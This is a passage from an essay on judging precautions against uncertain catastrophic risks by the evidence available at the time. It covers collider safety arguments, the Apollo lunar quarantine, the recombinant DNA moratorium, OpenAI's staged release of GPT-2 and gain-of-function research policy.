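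Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identifies a basic error in this reasoning. Suppose strangelets destroy half of the remaining planets in each billion years after formation. Early and late planets would then have lost the same share by the age of 4.6 billion years, so we can't infer the danger from when the survivors formed. The argument works only if the catastrophe also stops new planets from forming in the same place. Strangelets would not do that, but vacuum decay would. Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the date mainly for vacuum decay, and that part of their case seems to survive. Kent also objected that on cautious assumptions the Brookhaven review supported a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

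If Thomas is right that survivors can treat their survival as evidence, Tegmark and Bostrom did not need this detour.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made an objection that applies to every figure so far. A calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is flawed. Then

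P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and 1 chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. The risk is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The reader's answer is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. If that number replaced the report's figure, the reader's answer would still be one in a million.

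A 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is seriously flawed is not an unreasonably high estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received close scrutiny. They counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing an error. Entire theories can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.

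For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

This is the weakest part of their case, because a mistake in a paper about white dwarfs does not by itself make a disaster likely. Even someone who had never read the safety report could say that a disaster required extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that did not evaporate, and the loss of their electric charge. Suppose the chance that the LHC can make black holes is 1 in 100, the chance that they are stable is 1 in 1,000, the chance that stable ones become neutral is 1 in 100, and the chance that the argument from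 dense stars fails is 1 in 100. The product is one in a billion, or about 6.5 expected deaths, which is far below 1,000 but still not negligible.

Each figure has to be the chance that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have already failed, so a single misunderstanding that defeated several at once would make the overall probability much higher. The argument about black holes handles this problem well. If evaporation failed, the loss of charge would probably fail too, which would make the black holes easier to rule out. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for this layered approach but still wanted more work before the LHC started.

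Some people object that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific ways a collider might destroy the Earth.

### What the quiet runs add

Suppose both machines complete their planned collisions without harm. By the rule of three, their records leave open the following risks per collision.

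| Danger | Collisions in the run | Highest risk the run leaves open | Limit from cosmic rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangelets at RHIC | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Vacuum decay at RHIC, gold only | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻³⁷ |
| LHC products dangerous at any speed | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻²² |

For strangelets, the limit from cosmic rays is 150 million times as strict as the limit from the run. The LHC's collisions add less than 0.001% to the number that cosmic rays have already caused on Earth.

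Only the collider run directly tests slow-moving collision products, but it is one trial of one programme. Without other evidence, a run that ends without disaster excludes only a risk above 95% for another run of the same length. It also can't rule out a black hole that is already inside the Earth and will take millions of years to grow.

The run also doesn't show whether the safety argument was sound. If Dar and colleagues had underestimated the risk limit for RHIC by a factor of a million, the correct limit would have been 2% instead of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the machine would still have had at least a 98% chance of running safely. The safety case for the LHC was strong before it started, and the Earth's survival since then has not vindicated it, because the Earth would very probably have survived even if the case had been badly flawed.

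A better test of the argument is one it could have failed without hurting anyone. The Moon argument assumed that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between gold nuclei, and that strangelets would emerge with a certain spread of speeds. RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron. Ellis and colleagues report that the same model described the particles from both copper and gold collisions, and that the particles' speeds were at least as widely spread as the argument had assumed. Different results would have made the Moon much weaker evidence.

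Ellis and colleagues also planned to test the furnace model, on which their case against strangelets rested, in the LHC's first days of colliding nuclei. They said 1,000 collisions would be enough for a first check. The whole programme would involve about as many collisions as RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹, so the check would carry about 1 part in 200 million of the total risk. If the model had failed, CERN could have stopped there. Searches for strangelets in lunar soil and in cosmic rays could also have undermined the argument without a collider.

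Ord and colleagues recommend that independent teams repeat the calculations to catch errors, and that one group try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another tries to assess it objectively. Kent wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the assessment, and everyone to agree on an acceptable risk before seeing the estimate.

The next collider will need new calculations. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They worked out which theories of extra dimensions would let a trapped black hole grow large within the lifetime of the solar system, and reexamined the limits from white dwarfs and neutron stars. The LHC's safety record could not replace this analysis, because it includes no collisions at the new machine's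 energy.

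## Precautions later judged needless: lunar quarantine, recombinant DNA and GPT-2

Outcome bias also works against people who decline to gamble. If the plant director had repaired the cracked vessel and engineers had later found it would have held anyway, her shareholders would have called the repair a waste, even though it was sensible when she ordered it.

If no harm follows a precaution, the danger may never have existed, the precaution may have prevented the harm, or people may have been lucky despite a useless precaution. Hackaday's *The Fake Moon Landing Quarantine* (2023) compares NASA's quarantine of the first Moon astronauts to paying a service to stop elephants from falling down the chimney, where the absence of falling elephants doesn't show that the service works.

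An uneventful record is especially poor evidence about whether a precaution was needed, and the better the precaution works, the weaker that evidence is. If a cracked vessel holds without repair, that slightly favours the engineers who thought the crack was shallow. A well-repaired vessel would hold whoever was right, so its survival does not help settle the argument. Better evidence comes from testing the hazard directly, checking the barrier for leaks, or looking at what happened where people took no precaution.

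| Case | Feared harm | Precaution | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar quarantine | Moon microbes infect people or overrun life on Earth | Three weeks' isolation of astronauts, and tests on Moon rocks behind barriers | Apollo 11, 12 and 14, 1969–71 |
| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria spread cancer, toxins or antibiotic resistance | A halt to some experiments, then containment rules | Halt 1974–75, rules from 1976 |
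| GPT-2 | Cheap machine-written fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | OpenAI withheld the larger versions and released them in steps | February to November 2019 |

### The odds of Moon germs

In 1960 a board of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that samples from the Moon might carry living organisms. The astronomer Carl Sagan repeated the warning two years later, thinking of the European explorers who killed millions by bringing smallpox and measles to peoples with no immunity.

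Few scientists expected to find life on the Moon. Elbert King, a NASA geologist, argued that its surface was as sterile as anyone could design, with no air or water, intense ultraviolet light and extreme temperatures. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, James Goddard of the US Public Health Service responded in 1965 by asking whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived in some sheltered spot. Nobody could be, so Goddard insisted on a strict quarantine, even if it cost $50 million.

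Goddard needed an estimate of the odds rather than certainty, because nobody can be certain that a new thing is harmless. In 1966 George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed flight programme, gave Congress two estimates of the chance of bringing back deadly material, first one in a hundred million and later one in a billion. Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, remarks on the tenfold change but mentions no new evidence that could explain it.

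Madan's *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity* quotes an influential scientist of the time who was less confident, thinking it perhaps 99% sure that Apollo 11 would bring back no lunar organisms. If 1 in 1,000 such organisms could cause a global catastrophe, the risk was 1 in 100,000, a thousand times Mueller's first figure.

The table below shows what the quarantine was worth under each estimate, assuming the worst case would have killed all 3.6 billion people then alive. It uses a cost of $100 million, although an archival study by the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot (2023) puts the true cost well above that.

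| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Cost per expected death averted, if the quarantine always works | The same, if it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 3.6 | $28 million | $280 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 36 | $2.8 million | $28 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36,000 | $2,800 | $28,000 |

American regulators now spend up to roughly $10 million to prevent one expected death. By that standard, the quarantine was well worth its cost if the less confident scientist was right. On Mueller's first figure, it was worthwhile only if it had at least a 28% chance of working. On his second, it was too expensive unless we also count the future generations who would never be born. The case for the quarantine therefore depended heavily on how likely it was to work.

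### A quarantine that leaked

NASA at first planned to keep the capsule sealed after it landed in the Pacific. A crane would lift it onto an aircraft carrier, and the astronauts would walk through a tunnel into a converted trailer. An aircraft would then carry them to a new laboratory in Houston, where they would wait out the three-week quarantine while technicians exposed plants and animals to Moon dust.

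By the time Apollo 11 took off in July 1969, NASA had good reason to expect its lunar quarantine to fail. In an October 1968 rehearsal, many of the gloves that technicians used to handle samples failed. An inspection that December found 140 deficiencies in the laboratory. In a full rehearsal the following March, every laboratory had at least one break in containment.

NASA also gave up on keeping the capsule sealed, because engineers feared that the crew might suffocate or drown inside. Instead, the capsule would vent its air on the way down and the astronauts would open the hatch at sea. The emergency rules allowed doctors to move a gravely ill astronaut to a hospital, which would have ended the quarantine in the case it was meant for. Carter also describes a 1967 agreement that required the federal agencies on the quarantine committee to be unanimous before acting against a mission. NASA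 was one of those agencies, so it could veto any attempt to stop a mission.

Anyone could have raised these objections without knowing whether the Moon was lifeless, and some people raised them before the flight. TIME's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*, published before the launch, quotes the Cornell microbiologist Martin Alexander, who called the plans hopelessly inadequate. He had heard people in the Apollo programme say, "Of course, it's a sham, but what else could we do?"

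The quarantine went about as badly as the rehearsals. Gloves tore, a sample bag leaked and a steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. According to Deccan Herald, Degroot found that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in the weeks after the crew returned, and that NASA largely hid the failures from the public. He concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

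The breaches confirmed what the rehearsals had indicated, but launching after the March rehearsal would have been careless even if every glove had held. The Moon's lifelessness doesn't excuse NASA either, because its officials had told the public they could protect the Earth from a threat they could not rule out.

NASA had a serious argument for opening the hatch, because the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank. If keeping the capsule sealed added a 1% chance of losing all three men, it added 0.03 expected deaths. On Mueller's first figure, the expected death toll from lunar germs was 36, so opening the hatch was more dangerous if it raised the chance of a germ escaping by even a tenth of a percentage point. NASA could reply that the laboratory leaked so badly that any germ would have escaped anyway, but in that case the $100 million it had spent achieved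 very little.

A better defence comes from the scientists who met in 1964 to plan the quarantine. They assumed that a lunar organism would eventually escape, and hoped to delay this until there was a vaccine. A leaky laboratory could still have provided some delay, but opening the capsule's hatch in the Pacific would not. NASA could have redesigned the recovery and repaired the laboratory if it had started earlier or landed later. Mueller admitted to Congress that NASA should have seen the need for the laboratory in 1961, three years before it did. By 1969 the only way to gain time was to give up President Kennedy's goal of a landing within the decade.

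### What the lunar tests showed

The tests in Houston found no lunar organisms, which was direct evidence about the hazard that the astronauts' good health could not provide. Some plants grew faster in Moon dust because it contained nutrients they could easily absorb. When bacteria died after contact with a deeper sample in 1970, NASA responded sensibly to the surprising result by keeping the quarantine for the next mission. It dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14.

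Poor containment also made the tests less reliable. Apollo 12 brought back a camera from a robotic probe that had spent more than two years on the Moon, and technicians found a common bacterium from the human throat inside it. They concluded that it had travelled to the Moon on the probe and survived, but the laboratory was so lax that the bacteria may have come from the technicians themselves. If the organism had been unfamiliar, they would have struggled to tell whether it came from the Moon or from contamination in the laboratory.

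A participant writing in The Planetary Report (1994) recalled a geochemist so impatient for his samples that he offered to eat some. The participant still thought the precautions had been worth the money, because the stakes were high and nobody had ever brought back a sample from another world. Those are good reasons to have had a quarantine, and to have had a much better one.

Mars is more likely than the Moon to have life, so the argument over quarantine will return when spacecraft bring back Martian rocks. McGill University describes a proposal to examine extraterrestrial samples in a containment facility on the Moon, on the grounds that no laboratory on Earth can be guaranteed to contain an unknown organism. The lifeless samples of 1969 and the astronauts' good health are little evidence against this proposal.

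### The halt to recombinant DNA experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and two colleagues reported joining the DNA of SV40, the monkey virus that had contaminated the polio vaccine, to genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. New methods soon let scientists copy DNA from almost any organism inside bacteria. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that *E. coli* carrying such genes could transmit cancer.

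In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or inserted DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed it. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to lift the halt. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalled that most participants were more excited about the work than worried by the dangers (Michigan Public, 2025).

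The scientists at the conference had very little data. Some were sure the research would lead to disaster, and others that it posed no risk. The conference recommended going ahead under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. The rules banned a few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens, and matched the precautions for the rest to the suspected danger. The four levels of physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed cabinets and airlocks.

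For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The standard for one class was that no more than 1 cell in 100 million should preserve the inserted DNA in the wild. A litre of bacterial culture contains about a trillion cells, so 10,000 might still survive if someone poured it down a sink. The rules therefore combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers and limited the size of cultures.

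The recombinant DNA rules were better designed than the lunar quarantine, because they gave the most suspect experiments the most protection and could loosen as evidence came in. In 1977 experts reviewed the evidence on the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. Two years later Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH reported a direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into the bacteria, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected mice with them. The mice did not become infected.

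The mouse experiment is much stronger evidence than four years without an accident, because the mice could have fallen ill without any person being harmed. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the end of the 1970s. An earlier test would have shortened the restrictions, and four years was a long time to wait for an experiment that bore so directly on what people feared.

### Berg's and Watson's verdicts

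Berg concedes that the scientists who saw no risk were right. He writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. By the rule of three, 300 million harmless experiments rule out a risk above 1 in 100 million per experiment. But very few of them resembled the experiments that worried people in 1974. If 1 in 1,000 did, the limit for those experiments rises to 1 in 100,000, and many of them took place behind the barriers whose necessity is in question. The mouse test and later knowledge of how genes work are better reasons to think the original fears were exaggerated.

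Berg still defends the halt, mainly because it earned the public's trust. The people with most to gain from the research had raised the alarm themselves, and more than a tenth of those at Asilomar were journalists, who were free to report the disagreements. He credits this openness with helping to prevent restrictive national laws. But his account leaves out the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University, which imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments in 1976. This suggests that the public was not fully reassured.

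James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed Berg's 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he wanted to end the halt without new rules. He later said he regretted signing. If he meant that the evidence available in 1974 didn't justify the fear, that is a fair criticism of the decision. The absence of disasters since then doesn't support that criticism, just as an outbreak wouldn't have refuted it. If the mice in the polyoma test had developed tumours, the letter would probably be widely admired today, although the reasoning behind it would be the same.

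The halt seems justified on the evidence available in 1974. It lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Scientists could resume those experiments at any time, but nobody could have recalled a cancer-causing gut bacterium. The detailed rules that followed were more burdensome, and the case for keeping them weakened with each reassuring test. Watson's complaint would be much stronger if the halt had lasted ten years.

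Critics also object that Asilomar left out subjects such as biological weapons, gene therapy and the ethics of altering living things. Berg replies that these were distant possibilities and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on immediate hazards. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons, but the participants could not have known that. They did know that governments had negotiated a treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect a month after the meeting, so they had some reason to discuss the subject.

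### Asilomar after fifty years

In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) reports on the Spirit of Asilomar, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting. He opens by saying that anyone who depends on insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar, because engineered microbes now make the drug. Gratitude for genetic engineering is easy to justify, but whether Asilomar deserves any depends on whether the public would otherwise have stopped the research, which nobody can test.

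In *Taking responsibility*, a critical assessment in *Science*, Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) describes Asilomar's legacy as a model in which scientists govern themselves to keep public trust. He thinks this secured their independence in the short run but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". His objection would hold even if every safety judgment at Asilomar had been correct, because it concerns who was entitled to make those judgments. It also challenges Berg's best argument for the halt.

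According to Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetically modified crops, the 2025 participants could not agree on a joint statement. Berg had predicted something similar in 2004. He thought a meeting on questions involving commercial interests and religious conflicts would end in acrimony. He also thought the first conference succeeded because its participants had one fairly technical problem and a common interest in solving it. Imitating Asilomar because it went well would repeat the mistake of judging by results. The American government tried a different kind of halt in 2014, pausing funding for some experiments on dangerous viruses.

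### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

In February 2019 the artificial intelligence company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, which let it write passages of its own. In OpenAI's best-known example, GPT-2 continued a sentence about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes as a plausible news report that quoted an invented scientist.

OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 but held back the full one, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It feared that people would use the full version to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI said it was unsure whether withholding the model was the right decision and called it an experiment.

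Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full GPT-2 model was absurd. Some accused the company of seeking publicity or contradicting its name, and newspapers called the model too dangerous to release. Others joked that their own laboratories had made breakthroughs too frightening to publish. Part of the criticism was sound from the start, since researchers could not fully check claims about a model they did not have. The decision became easier to mock as months passed and nothing terrible happened, but that had no bearing on whether it was right when OpenAI made it.

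*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes a staged release, in which OpenAI put out larger and larger versions at intervals to leave time to study risks and benefits. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

| Version | Released in 2019 | Average credibility of its text, out of 10 |
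|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | November | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a study by Cornell University researchers, who were among the outside partners OpenAI enlisted during the delay. They asked people to rate text produced by each version. The full model was barely more convincing than the version already public, so withholding it from August to November could have prevented very little. That was a good reason to release it. OpenAI could not have known in February how small the difference would be, and the partnerships were a sensible way to find out.

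OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones.

By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse", but misuse would have been hard to notice. Detectors performed poorly, so a spammer could have used GPT-2 to write a thousand product reviews without anyone realizing. A better test came in August, when two graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size, trained at a computing cost of about $50,000. No wave of fake news followed, which suggests that the full GPT-2 was not very dangerous, though by November their copy had been available for less than three months.

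The copy also showed that determined people could build the model themselves, so withholding it at best delayed misuse by those with less money or skill. *Staged release*, a later essay about models that companies keep on their own servers, argues that releasing in stages matters most when a developer is bad at assessing risk beforehand and at preventing misuse afterwards. In 2019 OpenAI had few tests for harmful uses, and once it published a model's parameters it could neither monitor users nor take the model back. By that reasoning, releasing GPT-2 in stages made more sense than it would for a well-tested model that the developer can switch off.

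### Judging GPT-2 by what came after

People have since used larger models for every misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list. Fraudsters use them to write phishing emails, and website owners use them to fill fake news sites. In 2024 OpenAI began to publish regular reports on accounts it had closed, including those of covert political campaigns that used its models to write articles and comments. It judged that most of these campaigns reached few real readers. The list did not include the most serious misuses that developers now test for, such as help with hacking or biological weapons.

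Concluding from the later misuse of much stronger models that OpenAI was right after all would also be judging by results. That misuse shows that OpenAI had identified real kinds of harm, but not that GPT-2 could have caused them on a large scale. GPT-2's text often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, and a criminal in 2019 could usually do better by hiring a cheap writer.

In March 2025 OpenAI itself described GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution relative to a model's apparent power, and said that it now preferred to learn by releasing systems gradually. Miles Brundage, who had led the company's policy research before leaving and had co-written the 2019 report, publicly objected that GPT-2 had itself been released gradually. He asked for evidence that the caution had been disproportionate at the time. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine in hindsight,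 but denied that this made it responsible given what was known then.

Brundage had the better argument about February 2019. The delay kept the full model from outside researchers for up to nine months, but OpenAI could end it at any time, whereas it could never have withdrawn the model after publishing it. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had written down how likely it thought each kind of misuse was and what evidence would lead it to release the model sooner. Without that record, critics cannot tell whether the caution was proportionate, and the 2025 verdict of "outsized" can rest only on the lack of trouble afterward.

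## Opinion on gain-of-function research before and after COVID-19

No disaster followed the recombinant DNA experiments or the release of GPT-2, so critics could call the precautions needless. Gain-of-function research poses the opposite difficulty because a pandemic did occur, and nobody has established whether research caused it.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a University of Minnesota news report, describes gain-of-function research as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists alter to increase their ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses may evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Critics fear that an altered virus will infect a laboratory worker and spread, or that somebody will release it deliberately. *COVID‐19 and the gain of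 function debates*, a 2021 paper, argues that better safety rules need a more precise definition of the experiments that cause concern.

### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two research teams wanted to know what would let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for the warning signs. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version contagious among ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment.

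*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the US government funded the work and that its own advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended against publishing it because they feared the details would help someone build a weapon. The board later supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

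In February 2012, almost eight years before COVID-19, *A Plea for Caution* warned of the danger of an accident. It said the research offered a limited benefit that depended on an unlikely event, and risked a pandemic that could kill millions. It conceded that nobody knew whether the altered strains could spread among people. In October 2014 the government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while the NSABB (2016) considered the risks and benefits.

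### One set of accident records, two estimates

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of gain-of-function research using American records of laboratory accidents from 2004 to 2010. Four workers in high-containment laboratories had caught infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%.

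4/2,044 × (0.05 to 0.60) ≈ 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory-year

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports the rest of the estimate, which is that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so one laboratory doing this work for one year would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Multiplying the lowest death toll by the lowest probability gives only 200, so the bottom of the published range seems to use the higher probability. Even 200 expected deaths is ten times the expected toll of running the cracked vessel for a month.

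In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier started from the same accident records but reached a much lower estimate by dividing the critics' risk by a series of factors. He calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Where the figure came from |
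|---|---|---|
| Ten staff, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | 4 | Accident records |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Studies of flu vaccines in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | His assumption, citing earlier studies |
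| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 | A worker meets one person or none instead of about 100 |
| The altered virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | His assumption, citing ferret experiments |

Together these factors divide the risk by about 40 million. Five of the eight concern how often workers become infected, and these account for a factor of about 2,000. The other three concern what happens after an infection and account for a factor of 20,000, almost all of it from the two factors of 100. The disagreement had little to do with how deadly the virus was, although Fouchier also thought the critics' fatality rates were far too high because mild cases of H5N1 go unrecorded.

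In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) argued that the absence of viral infections in the records did not justify dismissing the risk. By the rule of three, 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection rule out only a risk above about 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to their original figure of 0.2%. They added that workers in China, Singapore, Russia, Taiwan and the United Kingdom had caught infections in or from high-containment laboratories, and that laboratories usually underreport such infections. Fouchier conceded that the 2,044 laboratory-years included both less and more secure laboratories, so the true rate at the relevant security level was higher than the records suggested.

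Another weakness is that several of his safeguards can fail together. Drugs and quarantine both require somebody to notice the exposure, and the infections that get past the drugs will often be the ones nobody noticed. If staff miss one dangerous exposure in ten, the workers infected in those cases get no drugs and go home as usual. Even if vaccination alone makes them a tenth as contagious, the interval between escapes drops from 33 billion years to about 67 million.

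That is still a long time, but the possibility that Fouchier's argument is wrong matters more. Suppose there is a 99% chance that his reasoning is sound and a 1% chance that the true risk is the critics' lowest figure, 0.01% a year. The overall risk would then be about one in a million a year, roughly 33,000 times his estimate. Using the critics' range of death tolls, that means between 2 and 1,400 expected deaths a year from one laboratory. Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory should be much safer than the average one, and he gave good reasons. But he could not support a risk as low as once in 33 billion years, because no assumption about human behaviour is that reliable.

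Fouchier also pointed out that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so nature was much more likely than a laboratory to cause the next one. As with asteroids and colliders, a natural risk does not by itself justify adding an avoidable one. But the size of the natural risk matters if the research makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. If a laboratory adds a 0.1% chance of a pandemic each year, the research must reduce the roughly 3.3% annual natural chance by about a thirtieth to offset the added risk, assuming natural and laboratory pandemics would be equally bad. If the laboratory adds 0.01%, a reduction of one part in 330 is enough.

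Nobody had shown that the ferret experiments achieved either reduction. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that even a real benefit would not be enough if safer research could provide it, a condition they took from the Nuremberg Code. However small the risk, a defender of the experiments has to answer whether safer research could have provided the benefit, just as we can ask whether the plant director could have repaired the vessel.

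### Gryphon's comparison and the end of the pause

The government hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, for an eight-month study of the research's benefits and the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) explained that the firm measured how risk changes when scientists work with altered viruses instead of natural ones, because too much data about accidents was missing to estimate the absolute risk reliably.

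A comparison of this kind can show which experiments are worst, but not whether any of them are acceptable, because whether it is fine to double a risk can depend on how large the risk was to begin with. The public also had little time to examine the study. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, notes that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he commented only on the chapter on accidents.

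*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* still infers an absolute risk from Gryphon's report, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an American accident would start a pandemic. It gives a death toll of 4 million to 80 million for an outbreak of natural influenza from a laboratory. If an altered virus were equally deadly, that would mean between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year. These figures cover all such research in the United States, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's cover a single laboratory, so Gryphon's range is considerably lower than it first appears.

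In January 2017 the White House issued guidance for reviewing research on potential pandemic pathogens before funding it. That December the government adopted a similar framework and ended the pause. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question. This was a reasonable design, but nobody had yet measured the accident rates missing from Gryphon's analysis. In March 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande 2017), written by two members of the firm, had called for research to fill such gaps. Officials could have made that research a condition of restarting the experiments. This criticism would be fair even if COVID-19 had never happened.

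### Opinion and policy after 2020

COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, where the Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. In March 2020, 29% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the virus had come from a laboratory. By early 2023, about two-thirds told YouGov that it had probably or definitely come from a laboratory in China. The questions differed, which may explain part of the rise. Specialists were more sceptical. The 168 surveyed for a 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute report gave a research accident a 21% chance on average and a natural origin 77%.

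US policy became more restrictive. The government adopted broader rules in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and suspend work that might fall into that category. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 rules in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if that could have serious consequences for society. Research that only might have such an outcome can receive funding after an independent panel reviews it. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue their guidance, due in mid-November, and the review system is in place.

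The ban sets no threshold for how likely an escape must be. A laboratory with all of Fouchier's safeguards faces the same prohibition as one with none, so the dispute over his factors does not affect whether these experiments can be funded. The following two responses to the policy do not depend on where COVID-19 came from. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such work, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and thinks it would have stopped the H5N1 experiments. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

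The policy applies to privately funded experiments only indirectly. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the government has admitted stopping all of them would need new legislation. In August, NIH (2026) also proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines it issued after Asilomar with rules for all biological hazards.

### What is known about the origin of the virus

In January 2025 the CIA changed its assessment and judged a laboratory origin of COVID-19 more likely. Klepper (2025), in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reports that the agency had low confidence in this conclusion and had reached it without new intelligence.

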